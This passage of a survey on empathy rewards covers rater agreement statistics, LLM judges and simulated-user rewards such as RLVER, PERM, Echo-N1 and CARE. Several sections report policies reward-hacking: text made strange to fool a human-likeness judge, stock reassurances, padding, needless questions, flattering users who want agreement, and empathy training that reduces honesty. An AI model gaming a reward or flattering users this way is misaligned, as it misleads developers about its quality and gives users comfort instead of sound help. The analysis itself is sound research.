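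Newer systems have mostly replaced the fixed classifier with language models that judge replies or play the user. In *PERM*, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier rewards ignored the seeker's side of the exchange, which often led to templated replies or too little emotional support. *Echo-N1* still adds a separate reward for sounding human to its empathy reward, much as PARTNER added fluency and coherence. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward whose criteria adapt to the conversation can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

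## What agreement between raters shows

Developers usually defend an empathy score by saying that raters agree on it. Crowdworkers agreed with one another when they labeled replies for EPITOME, and researchers who use an LLM judge report how closely its ratings match people's. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same items the same scores, beyond chance. This reliability matters for a reward because a model can learn little from labels that depend mostly on who did the rating. But raters may agree because they all recognize empathy or because they all respond to the same stock phrase, and the agreement figure alone can't distinguish these explanations.

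### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters read 100 replies and decide whether each contains a strong interpretation. Both say no to 85 replies and yes to 5. They split on the other 10, with each rater saying yes to half of them. They agree on 90% of the replies, which sounds impressive. But each rater said yes only 10 times, so they would agree on 82% even if they had handed out their answers at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

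κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a fairer measure than the raw agreement of 0.90, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 replies in which at least one of them found a strong interpretation.

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, but on EPITOME's scale a 0 against a 2 is a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives larger differences more weight, then divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. The usual weights are squared differences, so 0 against 2 counts four times as much as 1 against 2. Suppose two raters each give 60 replies a 0, 20 a 1 and 20 a 2, and they disagree on 10 of the 100 replies. Ordinary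 kappa is 0.82. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if all the disagreements are between 1 and 2, but 0.69 if they are all between 0 and 2.

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It estimates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled scores, so a rater who is consistently stricter than the others lowers alpha. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is about −1.

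Researchers disagree about how high these figures should be. Under one common convention, a kappa above 0.60 counts as "substantial" agreement, but Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

### How noise limits a score

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If the errors are random, and so unrelated to both T and the construct C, then

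corr(X, C) = corr(T, C) × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the score's correlation with the construct is at most the square root of the score's reliability. Kumar and colleagues give a mean kappa of 0.46 for experts using EPITOME, which would limit the correlation to about 0.68, but the individual figures in their table average about 0.55, which would limit it to 0.74. Using kappa as the reliability is an approximation that works best when raters use the scale in similar ways.

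A score can fall far short of the limit. For example, raters who judged replies only by length could agree perfectly, but their scores might have almost no correlation with empathy.

Averaging several raters' scores raises the limit on how strongly the ratings can correlate with the construct. With three raters whose individual reliability is 0.46, the average has a reliability of about 0.72 and a limit of 0.85. Training a scorer on thousands of labels also averages out random errors, so the scorer can track the construct better than the labels it learned from.

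Neither method removes mistakes that raters share, which are more dangerous in a reward than random lapses of attention because a policy can learn to exploit them. For example, it can learn that raters give too much credit for "I feel the same way". Shared mistakes also make raters agree more, so a high kappa can partly reflect errors that a policy will exploit.

### Crowdworkers and experts

Sharma and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.69 for EPITOME, averaged over pairs of crowdworkers who had each rated more than 50 of the same posts. This compares well with the values of about 0.60 found in earlier research on empathy in face-to-face therapy. The workers had received 30 minutes to an hour of phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Only one worker labeled each reply in the dataset itself.

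Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts, all co-authors, rate 50 conversations from each of four datasets, using each dataset's own questions. The datasets were EPITOME, Lend an Ear, Empathetic Dialogues, which has general questions about a reply's empathy, relevance and fluency, and Perceived Empathy, whose questions are mostly about how a reply would make its recipient feel. The table gives weighted kappas for some of the 21 questions. Ratings from the crowd and from the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are each compared with the median of the experts' ratings.

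| Question | Expert pairs (median) | Experts and crowd | Experts and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
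| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The low agreement on interpretations is troubling, since this is the part of EPITOME closest to understanding. However, it may be due more to one rater than to the question. Two of the experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.62), but both agreed much less with the third (0.26 and 0.29).

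The experts also got only a brief overview and the same questions as the crowdworkers, whereas communication researchers normally train coders together until they agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their figures a conservative lower bound on what experts could achieve. Lack of training may explain why the experts agreed less than Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did, but the two studies also used different versions of kappa and different samples. Training can raise agreement by teaching raters to read more carefully or merely to count the same phrases, and kappa does not distinguish between these.

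Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, while experts found them in 20%. PARTNER's reward came from a classifier trained on EPITOME labels. If the experts are right, that classifier learned to give top marks too easily for interpretations, the mechanism that matters most.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

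For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Their ratings matched the crowd's better (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' (0.11), which weakens the case for developers using experts' labels. But the closer match may only mean that seekers and crowdworkers are both generous. Seekers mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and weighted kappa penalizes differences in level. An expert who ranked replies exactly as seekers did but scored them all two points lower would get a low kappa.

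Even so, 0.11 is very low, and these results don't show that experts can tell how a reply made someone feel. Expert labels suit a reward for expressed empathy better than one for perceived empathy. A developer who asks users for ratings instead has to correct for their tendency to rate generously.

Low agreement also makes it harder to judge a trained policy. Ma and colleagues had three people rate replies from EmpRL and other systems on five-point scales, and agreement was only 0.24 to 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. It was 0.41 to 0.47 when the raters chose between two replies instead. The higher agreement on choices fits the common practice of training reward models on comparisons, though the choices were about overall quality while the ratings were about separate qualities. Fleiss' kappa also counts a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and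 a 5. Average ratings over 100 replies are much steadier than single ratings, so the comparison of systems can still be informative.

### When experts share a guide and still disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists more preparation, having them practice together for 90 minutes with a detailed rating guide. The psychiatrists then scored 360 replies that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had written to invented users with mental health problems. Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from raters or error. It was 0.20 for empathy and validation, and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across all eight qualities they rated.

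Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist consistently applied a different standard. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. The third put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits. The third gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance. But alpha also turns negative when one rater is much stricter than the rest, so the psychiatrists did not necessarily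 rank the replies in opposite orders.

Averaging the ratings does not resolve this kind of disagreement. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average reflects a standard none of the psychiatrists holds. A policy trained on it might learn to add an AI reminder to every reply, because the reminder would greatly raise one psychiatrist's ratings and probably lower the others' only slightly.

The low reliability may exaggerate the disagreement. Four capable models probably wrote replies of fairly similar quality, and reliability falls when items are alike, even if the raters are just as careful. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three raters. But a reward has to distinguish between replies that one policy might write, which will often be just as similar. Ratings that can't do this are of little use for training, even if the raters never differ by much.

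### Do raters agree on what is easiest to imitate?

Kumar and colleagues found that experts generally agreed more about qualities with clear markers, such as questions and advice. Their results suggest that these qualities may also be the easiest for a policy to imitate, although the researchers did not test this. If raters do agree most about the qualities that are easiest to imitate, developers who choose a reward for its high reliability will tend to choose one that a policy can satisfy with empty phrases.

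Raters do not always agree on visible markers. Experts' median agreement was only 0.43 on "Demonstrating understanding", which is about paraphrasing they can see on the page, but 0.60 on "Understood", which requires them to guess how another person would feel. Fluency is also visible and had a kappa of 0.28, although this may be because most of the replies were similarly fluent. An AI reminder is easy to see, but the psychiatrists still disagreed because they did not all think one was necessary. Visible markers seem to improve agreement only when raters agree on how much the markers matter.

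Low agreement between raters does not make a quality hard to fake, at least when a classifier scores it. Experts agreed least about interpretations, yet when Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues inserted the stock phrase "I feel the same way" into irrelevant conversations, the EPITOME classifier labelled it as an interpretation almost every time. A policy can exploit a noisy score if the score has a consistent weakness.

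*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) provides a more direct test. Jisun found patterns of internal activity that distinguished high from low empathy in three language models, then strengthened those patterns while the models wrote to see which scores changed. Two LLM judges agreed well about the emotional side of empathy (alphas of 0.70 to 0.84) and poorly about the cognitive side (−0.02 to 0.44). Strengthening the emotional pattern raised the EPITOME classifier's score for emotional reactions by 0.29 out of 2 in Qwen but by only 0.05 in Gemma. Strengthening the cognitive pattern had no measurable effect.

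So the quality that judges agreed about was the one Jisun could change, as the dilemma predicts. But the effect was small in two of the three models, and the cognitive measures were too insensitive to show whether the cognitive side had changed. Jisun also did not show that human readers would notice a difference in empathy.

The dilemma is therefore plausible but far from a general law. A developer has good reason to reject a score that raters cannot agree on, but high agreement is weak evidence that the score will stay valid when a model is trained to maximize it. Giving raters better information might also help, because those who disagree about an interpretation often cannot know what the seeker felt.

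### Language models as raters

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the LLM judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The median kappa was 0.60 for the judge and 0.58 for pairs of experts. Crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33, which makes LLM judges a reasonable alternative to crowdworkers.

The comparison does favor the judge somewhat. The judge's prompt included three examples with experts' scores, and Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than any one expert's rating. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, reports kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between its LLM judges and the mean of two experts. It warns that, because the experts' ratings are averaged, such figures can exceed the agreement between experts even when the judges aren't better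 raters.

One important exception was whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions. The judge's kappa with the experts on this question was 0.17, while the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.49. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did poorly on it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may do better. But a policy trained against a judge with this weakness could become dismissive without losing much reward, even though the judge's overall agreement with experts looked excellent.

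#### Severity and halo

Two judges can also rank items equally well and still use very different standards. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed far more in severity, or how strictly they scored on average. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. Eleven of the 12 were stricter than the human raters. By contrast, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that LLM judges of mental health conversations systematically gave higher ratings than people did.

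A constant difference in severity between judges matters less for training than for grading students, because adding the same number to every reward does not change which policy scores highest. The difference becomes a problem if the developer uses a fixed pass mark or changes judges during training. Sunkavalli found that the average score dropped by 133 points when the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A developer who made that switch during training could easily think the policy had got worse.

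The halo effect is probably a bigger problem for rewards with several parts, because a judge's good overall impression of a reply may raise its score on every part. PERM's harmonic mean penalizes a reply for being weak on one quality only if the judge gives that quality a low score. Human experts have this problem too. Kumar and colleagues found that for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions and all three Empathetic Dialogues questions, experts' answers to the other questions in the same set predicted more than 90% of the variation in their answers. Questions that overlap this much measure something close to one overall impression, so experts' fairly high agreement on the Perceived Empathy questions does not show that they can judge nine separate qualities.

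It is unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they showed at least as much as trained human raters. A later check of judges and people on the same essays and traits reversed the result, and no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Asking a judge to score each quality in a separate call is a fairly simple way to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli did this with six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation that measured halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

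Asking a judge the same question several times helps less, because repetition averages out the judge's random variation but not its biases, which a policy can still exploit. Most of Sunkavalli's judges were already consistent with themselves after a single call. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge differed more from the human ratings than two trained people differed from each other.

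#### Statistics that describe the replies

Some reliability statistics borrowed from psychology provide little information about an LLM judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three that researchers can calculate without knowing the correct verdicts. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes-or-no items on a checklist rank the responses.

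Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, which would suggest mediocre reliability, but it was only 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

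The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for the probability that a judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five items out of ten, Haiku made the right decision 93% of the time. Its dependability index was 0.60, and a judge that never erred would have scored only 0.54. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for a perfect judge, because it counts the choice of checklist items as a source of error.

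Zhu recommends reporting the judge's actual mistakes. The judge, Haiku, accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. In one case, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve when the answer did not. The study covers one judge and one artificial task, but developers most need to know about errors like these before using a judge as a reward, because a policy gains reward from false acceptances and may need only a few faulty checklist items to do so.

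Such errors are harder to find for empathy because there is no answer key. Zhu knew whether each answer mentioned an expansion valve, but a developer checking whether a judge recognizes understanding can usually compare it only with other raters' opinions. When there are no correct verdicts to check against, Zhu suggests rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much its scores change. This can reveal an unstable judge, but not one that gives the same wrong score under every wording.

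## Rewards from simulated users and rubric judges

With a simulated user, the developer can decide before a conversation starts who the user is and what they want, which seems to provide the correct answers that an empathy score otherwise lacks. Several recent systems take their reward from simulated users. Others give an LLM judge a detailed rubric based on a theory of empathy. Both approaches cover more of empathy than EPITOME's three grades do, but in both the score is still a language model's judgment.

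### How RLVER produces a reward

RLVER trains a policy through conversations with simulated users. Wang and colleagues, a team at Tencent, presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The simulator comes from SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had designed for testing models, not training them. A training conversation works like this:

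1. A language model invents a person from three character traits, three things they might say to friends, and an age.
2. It writes the event behind the conversation, the user's open goal and a hidden intention. It also writes rules for how this person would react to different kinds of reply.
3. The policy answers the user's opening message.
4. The simulator works through a series of questions about how the answer would make this person feel. It writes down the person's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
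5. The simulator writes the user's next message in light of the new score, and the cycle repeats for up to ten turns. The conversation stops early if the user gets what they wanted or the score drops to 0.
6. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 such scenarios. Its average final score on 100 new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, compared with 82.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its accuracy on a set of math problems dropped by only about one point.

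This reward addresses two weaknesses of EPITOME. It targets perceived empathy, though only in simulated users. Because these users want different things, a policy that gives them all the same answer should do badly with some of them.

However, this reward can encourage flattery. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. Agreeing is the surest way to cheer up such a user, whether or not they are right. Other users want help reflecting on what they did, so flattering everyone would not be the best strategy. But a policy that learns to tell these users apart has learned when flattery raises its reward, which does not depend on whether the user deserves the reassurance.

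### What "verifiable" means here

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", which usually describes rewards for tasks such as math problems, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Nobody can check this way whether a person feels better. Wang and colleagues call their scores verifiable because the simulator derives each change from the persona, the conversation and the user's goals, and writes out its reasoning. They also call the scores deterministic, and argue that the scores avoid the opacity that makes learned reward models easy to hack.

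A developer can therefore read why a score changed, which helps find mistakes. But the reasoning comes from the simulator, and nothing outside it confirms that a real person would react that way. A simulator that always gives the same conversation the same score is reliable but not necessarily valid. This consistency could even help a policy exploit the score, because a trick that worked once would keep working. Both *Echo-N1* and *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describe empathetic conversation as non-verifiable, which seems the more accurate term.

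The hidden intention comes closest to an answer key. It exists before the conversation begins, so a developer could check whether the policy had worked it out. But RLVER's reward depends only on how good the simulated user feels at the end, and a policy might improve that feeling without identifying the intention.

### The case for the simulator

The developers' main evidence of validity is a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a client's relationship with a helper, including how well the helper understands the client and how sincere the helper is. The psychologist behind the questionnaire also developed the empathy cycle that PERM is based on. A correlation that high with clients' answers would be impressive.

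Zhang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the simulator's written inner thoughts on 12 statements from the inventory; no clients answered it in this case. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator, so the same model usually produced the emotion scores, the thoughts that explained them and the questionnaire ratings of those thoughts. Agreement among these three outputs is to be expected. Campbell and Fiske would put this kind of agreement near the reliability end of their continuum, because the two methods are so similar.

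Zhang and colleagues also found that SAGE ranks models quite differently from Arena, a leaderboard for general chatbot quality. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, since the emotion score is apparently not just another measure of general quality, but it does not show what the score does measure.

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the default simulator both to train their RLVER policy and to evaluate it, so the policy could have learned what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly rather than what comforts people. *Evolving Support Priorities* later partly addressed this concern by repeating the benchmark with three other models as judges. The RLVER policy beat the untrained model by 33 to 46 points, compared with 66 points in the original evaluation. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but at least half of the improvement seems to remain with different judges.

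### What the policy learned to say

Wang and colleagues trained some policies to write out their reasoning before each reply and others to reply directly. The direct-reply policies tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". One of them still scored 61.7, compared with 79.2 for a policy that reasoned first and was trained with the same algorithm. The direct-reply policy did offer more than stock phrases, since an LLM judge gave it the highest rating of any version for practical suggestions. Even so, the simulated users seem to have been fairly easy to please with generic reassurance.

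The policy that reasoned before replying developed differently. This time DeepSeek-V3 labeled the strategies in each reply. By its labels, praise became more common, and what the researchers call "deep empathy" became more than eight times as common. That category includes working out the user's hidden intention, which is close to functional empathy, and self-disclosure, which a language model would have to invent. The published curves combine the two, so they do not show how much each contributed to the rise.

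The developers checked for padding, a familiar exploit. Replies did not simply get longer as scores rose, and the reasoning policies were often more concise than the others. Length therefore cannot fully explain the higher scores, but the policies may still have been rewarded for short, ingratiating replies.

### Users who don't cooperate

In *Can You Break RLVER*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested RLVER's policies on simulated users who manipulated, escalated or demanded that the chatbot take their side, as real users sometimes do. They designed six types of hostile conversation and deducted points for formulaic replies. They ran trained and untrained models, with and without a reasoning step, through the same scenarios, for 480 conversations in total.

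The trained policy that reasoned first got an average final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. None of the trained policy's conversations collapsed, and it detected hidden intentions 47% more often. These results count against the suspicion that RLVER taught only a few phrases that work on friendly users.

Deeraj S K and colleagues also used a separate Emotional Consistency Score to distinguish tracking a user's emotional state from improving it. Training made the policy better at improving simulated users' emotional states, but its tracking was not significantly different from the untrained model's (p = 0.650).

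This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the policy learned the signs of understanding without the substance. With a p-value of 0.650, the study found no clear difference, but there may still be one. The measure also covers only tracking that shows in what the model writes, so it would miss a policy that followed a user's feelings without displaying it. The improvement in detecting hidden intentions is evidence against this interpretation, since finding out what someone wants is a kind of understanding. Deeraj S K and colleagues interpret the gap as one between behavior and legibility within this family of simulators, and say that it is not evidence about internal understanding or readiness for clinical use.

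The untrained model scored 0.761 with hostile users but only 13.3 out of 100 on RLVER's own benchmark. The two scales are probably not comparable, so the 0.963 does not show an improvement over 79.2.

### Scoring both sides of the exchange

PERM, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from RLVER's), bases its reward on the three phases of the empathy cycle instead of a simulated conversation. In the first phase, the supporter takes in the seeker's state. To make this phase possible to score, the policy has to write an analysis of the seeker before it replies. One prompt asks a judge to score whether the analysis identifies the seeker's emotion, its cause and any unspoken need. Two other prompts ask for scores of how well the reply expresses understanding and how the seeker would probably receive it.

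Rewarding the analysis is an attempt to fix EPITOME's underrepresentation of understanding. A stock phrase in the reply does not raise the analysis score, and the harmonic mean ensures that a low analysis score lowers the whole reward. But GPT-4o-mini judged all three phases. The seeker's "perspective" is that model's guess about how someone would react, and the theory's two sides are both scored by the same judge, using different instructions.

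The judge may also reward replies that attribute feelings to users who don't have them. In the paper's showcase example, Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The preferred reply tells her that such moments can be "a little bittersweet", and she responds that she is exhausted and needed comfort. PERM's rubric gives noticing fatigue beneath a surface calm as an example of good understanding. That reading fits Emily, but another mother who sent the same message might just be enjoying the quiet. A policy rewarded for finding hidden feelings could learn to assume them even when the user means only what they wrote.

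Wang and colleagues tested PERM on EQ-Bench3, in which an LLM judge rates emotional intelligence out of 100. PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.1 to 66.6, while RLVER's released policy scored 61.8 and a policy trained with PARTNER's reward scored 59.7. In a blinded study, about 70% of participants preferred PERM, which is better evidence than the benchmark scores because people made the judgments.

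PERM's penalty for flattery also covers factual errors. It is doubtful that such additions to an empathy reward are enough. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for empathy and extra terms for length and response quality. The model's empathy score rose, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest about its own beliefs and slightly more sycophantic. The experiment was preliminary, with one model and one training run. Shi and colleagues suggest scoring empathy and correctness together in future rewards.

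### Judges that a policy learned to fool

*Echo-N1* describes severe reward hacking in a system much like these. Its developers wanted replies that sounded human, and at first they used a leading general-purpose model to classify each reply as written by a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the policy produced increasingly strange text that the judge classified as human. They collected these outputs and found that other leading models also had trouble judging them.

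The developers concluded that they had to train their own judges. An early version received only the reply, and policies trained on it wrote sentences that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation. So the developers also trained the judge on conversations in which they had replaced the user's last message with one from elsewhere, so that it had to assess whether the reply fitted. This could also have helped EPITOME's scorer, which barely needed the seeker's post.

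For empathy, *Echo-N1* rejects scalar reward models, which output only a number, as too easy to hack. It instead trains a generative judge that first writes out what the particular user seems to need, then compares the policy's reply with a reference reply of middling quality. The policy gets credit only for beating the reference. The paper concludes from tests with a scalar model that the reference is necessary, and it reports stable training with the finished judges.

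One advantage of a yes-or-no reward over a score with no upper limit is that adding more sympathetic phrases earns nothing once a reply beats the reference. But the judge can still be wrong about which reply is better, and a trick that reliably beats the reference still earns the full reward.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained policies to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, rather than to be empathetic. A judge compared each prediction with the real reply and awarded up to two points for similar meaning and complete information. Over training, the reward rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the policy reasoned first, but the policies assigned the real replies lower and lower probability. When human raters chose between a policy's line and the real one, they never chose the judge-trained policies' lines, whereas they had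 chosen the untrained model's 36.5% of the time.

The policies learned to be wordy and excessively polite, and they kept reaffirming what the other person said and asking needless questions. Several of these habits would pass for markers of empathy. Filters and a reward for appropriate length removed some of the exploits, but others replaced them. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would have helped.

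Reasoning before replying made the exploitation worse here, but in RLVER it led to fewer stock phrases. Gandhi and colleagues found that reasoning also helped when they rewarded the policy for giving the real human reply a high probability. Reasoning seems to make a policy better at whatever is rewarded, so it cannot make up for a bad reward.

### Effort in the right direction

In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to make the score itself resistant to empty displays. EMPA tests whole conversations, and developers can also use it as a source of reward. In SAGE, one model both plays the user and scores the conversation, which *Echo-N1*'s developers had criticized as inviting collusion. EMPA gives these jobs to separate agents, and the one playing the user isn't given the scoring criteria.

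EMPA describes a user's needs along three dimensions: cognitive (being understood), affective (having their feelings accepted) and proactive (becoming able to act). A reply also gets a value on each dimension, which can be negative if it does harm. The score for a turn is

ΔE = |v| · cos θ

where |v| is the strength of the reply and θ is the angle between what it offers and what the user needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user needs no help understanding the problem, but needs acceptance and help to act in a ratio of 4 to 3. A reply worth 2 points of acceptance then scores 1.6. A reply worth 2 points of analysis scores 0, however brilliant the analysis. If the analysis also costs the user a point of acceptance, the reply scores −0.8.

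Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the user as well as the wording of the reply. They took 251 replies that suited the user and reversed some of the user's priorities without changing the text. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, whereas a scorer that responded only to phrases would have given the same score. The median drop was small, at 0.17.

They then replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell by an average of 4.36 points, while a simpler score rose by 1.65. The paper describes the simpler score in its text as one that ignores direction and labels it a direct LLM judge in its table. EMPA's result is good for a test but less reassuring for a reward, because about 15% of the empty replies scored higher than the ones they replaced. The researchers wrote these replies to be bad, whereas a policy in training would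 search for empty replies that score well.

### A rubric that changes every turn

CARE, the system in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, writes a new rubric at each turn. A model reads the conversation so far, divides the total weight among EMPA's three dimensions and lists specific criteria for each. A second model scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of the average scores for each dimension.

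The developers first trained the rubric writer on 1,500 example rubrics. Then, using 2,800 pairs of replies, they rewarded it for rubrics that favored the reply human annotators had chosen. Before this second stage, the rubrics put understanding first in almost every turn of the conversation. Afterward, they put acceptance of the user's feelings first until around the eighth turn, when understanding overtook it. The developers did not specify this order, which matches the common advice to comfort people before analyzing their problems.

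Both the changing weights and the changing criteria seem to matter. On RLVER's benchmark, the full system scored 91.4. Equal weights reduced this to 64.2, and a fixed set of six criteria reduced it to 41.6.

CARE could plausibly correct one kind of construct underrepresentation. A fixed score leaves out timing, and good advice given too early can feel dismissive. The system also writes the rubric before the reply and applies it to every candidate, so a reply can't influence the standard it has to meet.

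The rubric writer's only input is the transcript, so it has to infer what the user needs, and a wrong inference produces a rubric that rewards the wrong reply. Nothing checks a reply's claims about the user's feelings against what the user felt. The rubrics also match human preferences only moderately well. On 166 held-out pairs, the rubric gave the reply people preferred a higher score 59.4% of the time, gave the other reply a higher score 29.1% of the time, and otherwise tied. With an untrained rubric writer, the preferred reply scored higher 49.3% of the time.

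### Better validity or a harder target

The same paper compared several of these methods on three benchmarks. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for these figures.

| Policy | RLVER's benchmark | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 |
| PERM | 9.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| MICA | 79.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| CARE (in RLVER's training setup) | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 |

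PERM and RLVER each improved mainly on the test that most resembles their reward. PERM, which was trained with a rubric judge, gained on EQ-Bench3 and hardly at all with simulated users. RLVER gained with simulated users and hardly at all on EQ-Bench3, and it scored below the untrained model on EMPA with the other two judges. If both rewards had made the policy generally more empathic, each should have improved results on the other's test. Much of what the models learned seems specific to the method of measurement, as with the schoolchildren's ratings that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed.

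MICA and CARE improved on all three, so broader gains are possible. But CARE's most striking result deserves less weight, because it came on EMPA, whose three dimensions CARE adopted for its reward, and because it depends on the judge. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, CARE scored 38.4 on EMPA and the untrained model scored 23.0.

Theory seems to help. In PERM's experiments, a general-purpose reward model with no theory of empathy produced about a third of PERM's gain on EQ-Bench3. The developers used the theory to identify what the score was missing, and the parts they added closed some easy loopholes. But each added part is another judgment by a language model, usually made from the same transcript, so a mistake the judges share will affect every part of the rubric.

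Making the target harder is not enough either. Wang and colleagues trained RLVER with stricter simulated users, who accepted about a third of the policy's strategies instead of half and revealed less about what they needed. The resulting policies did worse, even in tests with the stricter users. In those tests, the policy that reasoned before replying scored 44.7 when trained with the stricter users and 59.6 when trained with the easier ones. The researchers think the strict users gave too little feedback to learn from.

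People have rarely judged the trained policies. In CARE's evaluation, 15 people with backgrounds related to psychology chose the best of three replies without knowing which system had written each. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This is good evidence that CARE's reward improved something people can recognize. But they chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, even though MICA had scored more than 30 points higher than RLVER on the simulated-user benchmark.

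## Politeness theory as a reward

Politeness looks like an easier target than empathy because its best-known theory includes a rule for how much politeness a situation calls for. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the theory in 1978, building on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, a person's desired self-image in dealings with others. Researchers have since applied the theory to language models in opposite ways. One team rewarded a model for sounding polite, while another counts some of the same habits as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

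### Face and the size of a threat

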